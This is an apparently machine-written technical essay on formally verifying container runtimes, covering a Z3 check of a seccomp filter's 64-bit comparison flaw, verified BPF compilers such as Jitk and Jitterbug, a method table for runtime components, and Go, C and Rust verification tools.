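A tester who tried 512 MiB, 2 GiB and 6 GiB would find nothing wrong. A solver can consider every length at once. Let $x$ be the length, $x_h$ its upper half and $x_l$ its lower half, so that $x = 2^{32}x_h + x_l$. Once the architecture and call number match, the policy requires $x \le 2^{30}$, while the program tests $x_l \le 2^{30}$. The question for the solver is whether any length satisfies

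$$x_l \le 2^{30}\ \wedge\ x > 2^{30}.$$

One does if $x_h$ is at least 1 and $x_l$ is small enough, and the simplest example is $x = 2^{32}$, or 4 GiB. This script puts the question to Z3, a widely used solver:

```python
from z3 import *

nr, arch = BitVecs('nr arch', 32)
length = BitVec('length', 64)
low, high = Extract(31, 0, length), Extract(63, 32, length)
LIMIT, X86_64 = 1 << 30, 0xC000003E

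this_call = And(arch == X86_64, nr == 77)
policy    = And(this_call, ULE(length, LIMIT))
program   = And(this_call, ULE(low, LIMIT))
repaired  = And(this_call, high == 0, ULE(low, LIMIT))

solve(program, Not(policy))     # a length such as 4294967296
solve(repaired, Not(policy))    # no solution
solve(policy, Not(repaired))    # no solution
```

The repaired program also loads byte 28 and refuses the call unless the upper half is zero. When it is zero, $x = x_l$, so the program and the policy apply the same test. The last query checks the opposite direction by searching for a call that the policy allows but the program refuses. With no solution in either direction, the two are equivalent.

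A result of "no solution" amounts to a proof covering every possible run of the filter, because BPF filters can jump only forward. Each instruction therefore runs at most once, and a tool can turn the whole program into one formula. The script's formulas are hand translations, and a real tool would have to generate them from the instructions.

Random testing would find this mistake quickly, because the program wrongly allows about a quarter of all 64-bit lengths. If the rule required one exact value, the same mistake would affect only about one random value in 4.3 billion.

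Real software has had errors of this kind. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-9893* (2019) reports that libseccomp, the library runc uses to generate filters, produced wrong 64-bit comparisons for <, >, ≤ and ≥ before version 2.4.0, and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. Arch Linux's *CVE-2019-9893 log* attributes the flaw to a 32-bit operator used for 64-bit comparisons, an error similar to the example above. Blain also used Z3 to find code in NASA's flight software framework that loses the upper 32 bits of an identifier on 32-bit machines. Blain's formulas cover short excerpts, so other parts of the program might prevent the error from doing harm.

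Comparing all 64 bits can also be wrong, because Linux uses only the lower 32 bits of some arguments, including the request number passed to ioctl. If a filter forbids a request number by comparing all 64 bits, it will let through a value that differs only in the upper 32 bits, which the kernel treats as the same request. The policy's formal meaning must therefore include how the kernel reads each argument, which a solver can't supply.

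The runtime should run the check on the exact program it is about to load, because runc adds its own instructions to libseccomp's output. Platforms start many containers with the same filter, so a runtime could store each result and call the solver only when the policy or program changes.

### From the filter to machine code

A correct filter can still fail if the kernel executes it wrongly. Linux usually translates BPF into machine code with a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which runs when a process loads the program. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), a study of flaws in the newer form of BPF, points out that a defect in this compiler can make the processor do something other than what the kernel approved. In one old example, Linux's compiler treated a 5-byte jump instruction as 6 bytes long, so another jump landed one byte past its target, where an attacker could place instructions.

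Wang and colleagues built Jitk in 2014 to close the gap between policy and processor. An engineer writes rules in a small policy language, and three lemmas connect them to the code that runs. If $p$ is the policy, $f$ the BPF filter and $n$ the machine code, then

$$p \approx f,\qquad \mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{encode}(f)) = f,\qquad f \approx n,$$

where $\approx$ means that both sides behave identically. The middle lemma covers the filter's journey into the kernel as a string of bytes. Other theorems state that the machine code always finishes and never exceeds a fixed amount of the kernel's stack. Jitk uses CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, for most of the last step.

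The Z3 script checks one filter at a time, whereas Jitk's proof covers its translator for every policy. An OCI runtime could adopt the one-filter check more easily, because the runtime could keep using libseccomp and check only its output.

Jitk's seccomp prototype has 520 lines of implementation, 420 of specification and 2,300 of proof, not counting CompCert. While proving it correct, the researchers found several wrong jumps in their own code and a missing check for division by zero. Their second translator, for a simpler language that Linux uses to monitor sockets, has fewer than half as many lines in total.

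Installing OpenSSH's filter took 21 milliseconds instead of 1, mostly because each installation launched a separate program. The researchers expected a permanent helper process to reduce the delay. Once installed, the compiled filter saved about 100 nanoseconds on each system call compared with the interpreter Linux used for seccomp at the time. At that rate, a process would have to make about 200,000 calls to recover the lost time, and many agent scripts make far fewer.

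Jitk's correctness still depends on the Coq checker, the OCaml compiler, an ordinary assembler, 70 lines of unverified connecting code and the rest of the kernel. It never supported 64-bit Intel processors, which most servers now use. Its theorems apply only to filters it accepts, so they wouldn't rule out a version that rejected valid ones.

Later work applied verification to the compilers that Linux ships. In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) describe Jitterbug, a tool for checking Linux's BPF compilers. These compilers translate one instruction at a time, so Jitterbug can check each translation as a separate, manageable problem. They report writing and verifying a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors and finding 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing compilers. They also contributed the changes to Linux, so users benefit without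 installing a research prototype.

Linux now converts a seccomp filter from the older BPF format to the newer one before compiling it, so containers need a proof of that conversion in addition to Jitterbug. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker inside the kernel for BPF programs that carry their own proofs.

### Which method suits which part

Few parts of a runtime need the most laborious kind of proof. The table lists a suitable method and the nearest precedent for each part. Most of the precedents come from other kinds of software.

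| Part of the runtime | What to establish | Suitable method | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser for config.json | No input crashes it or changes its meaning | Deductive proof | Binder's deserialiser, for crashes only |
| Namespaces, pivot_root and working directory | No step leaves a route back to the host | Model checking of a small design | None for a container runtime |
| Mounts and path lookups | Every write lands on the named object | Deductive proof with interference | WaVe, without interference |
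| Descriptors and environment | The program starts with nothing extra | Deductive proof and a final check | runc's own checks since 1.1.12 |
| Hooks | Image variables never reach a privileged hook | Comparison of two runs | SeKVM's noninterference proof |
| Dropping privileges | No order of steps leaves one behind | Bounded model checking | Firecracker's Kani harnesses |
| Seccomp filter | It allows exactly what the policy allows | Solver query on each filter | Jitk |
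| Cgroup limits | The right value reaches the right file | Bounded model checking | Firecracker's rate limiter |
| Network devices | Only listed devices enter the container | Final check | *NACRE*, for the timing of the check |

Mounts and path lookups would be the hardest part to verify, because the proof has to account for other processes at every step. Verifying them would also be the most useful, since the path flaws in runc, youki and crun all fall into this category. The libpathrs library already contains much of this code, so a proof could start there without waiting for a new runtime.

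### Tools for Go, C and Rust

Go makes runc the most awkward of the three main runtimes to verify. The Go verifier Gobra can't easily account for the threads and descriptors that Go's runtime manages on its own. runc's start-up stage is in C and needs a different tool. *youki*, the project page of the Rust runtime, describes a related problem for programmers, which is that Go requires special handling for the system calls a container runtime needs.

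C has the longest record of complete proofs. The proofs of seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM all cover C code, and CompCert can extend a result about C source to the compiled machine code. CBMC could search short functions in crun for errors with little preparation. However, a deductive proof about C must first establish that the code never uses an invalid pointer, which Rust's compiler checks automatically for most code.

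Rust offers the widest choice of current verification tools. Kani suits bounded checks, and Prusti and Verus can prove contracts. Verus specifications are "ghost code" that is left out of the finished program, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* explains, so they add no run-time overhead. Aeneas suits proofs that need more human direction. These tools are already used on real libraries. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists Verus proofs for a version of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library. None of the tools includes a model of mount or pivot_root, so modelling the kernel remains the largest task in any language.

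Rust is the sensible choice for a new core. It would also fit runc's direction, since libpathrs is already in Rust. runc's developers could move more privileged operations behind the same boundary over several releases and keep the rest of runc in Go. C would make sense only if the project needed a proof down to machine code, because Rust has no equivalent of CompCert ready for this work.

### Objections and replies

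Even a perfect runtime relies on an unverified kernel to isolate its container, which limits what a proof of the runtime can guarantee. On a shared server running hostile scripts, the kernel may be the greater danger. But every escape described in the sections on runc came from the runtime's own mistakes, and a correct core would prevent such mistakes regardless of the kernel. Nelson and colleagues conclude from Jitterbug that developers can build a verified component inside a large unverified system if they design the specification carefully. Operators can then address the kernel separately with gVisor or a short filter.

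The specification may also omit what matters. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which von Hippel cites, that a proof applies to a model and the world can depart from that model. For example, engineers can prove that a modelled power supply survives a listed set of faults, but not that a real ship will never lose power. A reader of von Hippel's essay adds that better specification tools don't remove the difficulty, because a checker can confirm that a program follows from its specification but not that the specification captures the world. Von Hippel agrees, and calls specification the missing piece without which the whole programme probably fails.

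The objection has less force against a container runtime than against a ship, because the runtime's surroundings are mostly software that developers can inspect and test. Developers can also test the specification against past flaws. runc 1.1.11 should fail it because of the leaked cgroup directory, and if runc passes, the specification is missing a rule. They could repeat this with every publicly recorded flawed version. A specification that rejects them all can still miss the next kind of flaw, as the formula for inherited authority would have missed the leak through NVIDIA's hook. That is a good reason to hold von Hippel's bug-hunting contests even after a proof exists.

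Frequent changes would be a serious problem for a proof of all of runc. A small core should change less often, and its developers could reject any change that breaks the proof, as Firecracker's developers already do with their Kani harnesses. The formal definition of what config.json means would also need updating. The Open Container Initiative says that version 1.1 of the OCI specification contained about 80 changes merged over three years, or roughly two a month. Not all of those affect isolation, so a small team could probably keep up. Funding is less certain. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short letter about the same programme, von Hippel concedes that formal oversight costs more than having no safety system and that companies may not want to pay for it.

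For an operator who must run untrusted code now, a microVM is the better choice. It puts a separate kernel between the code and the host, while a verified runtime would take years to build and still leave the host's kernel exposed. The answer is less clear for the developers of these systems, because microVMs also need trustworthy setup code, as the link flaw in Firecracker's jailer showed. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a version of Kata Containers in which the helper program inside each virtual machine is based on runc. Some operators also rent virtual machines that can't start others inside them, so ordinary containers are their only practical option. A verified path library would help in all these cases, and developers could finish it long before a complete runtime.
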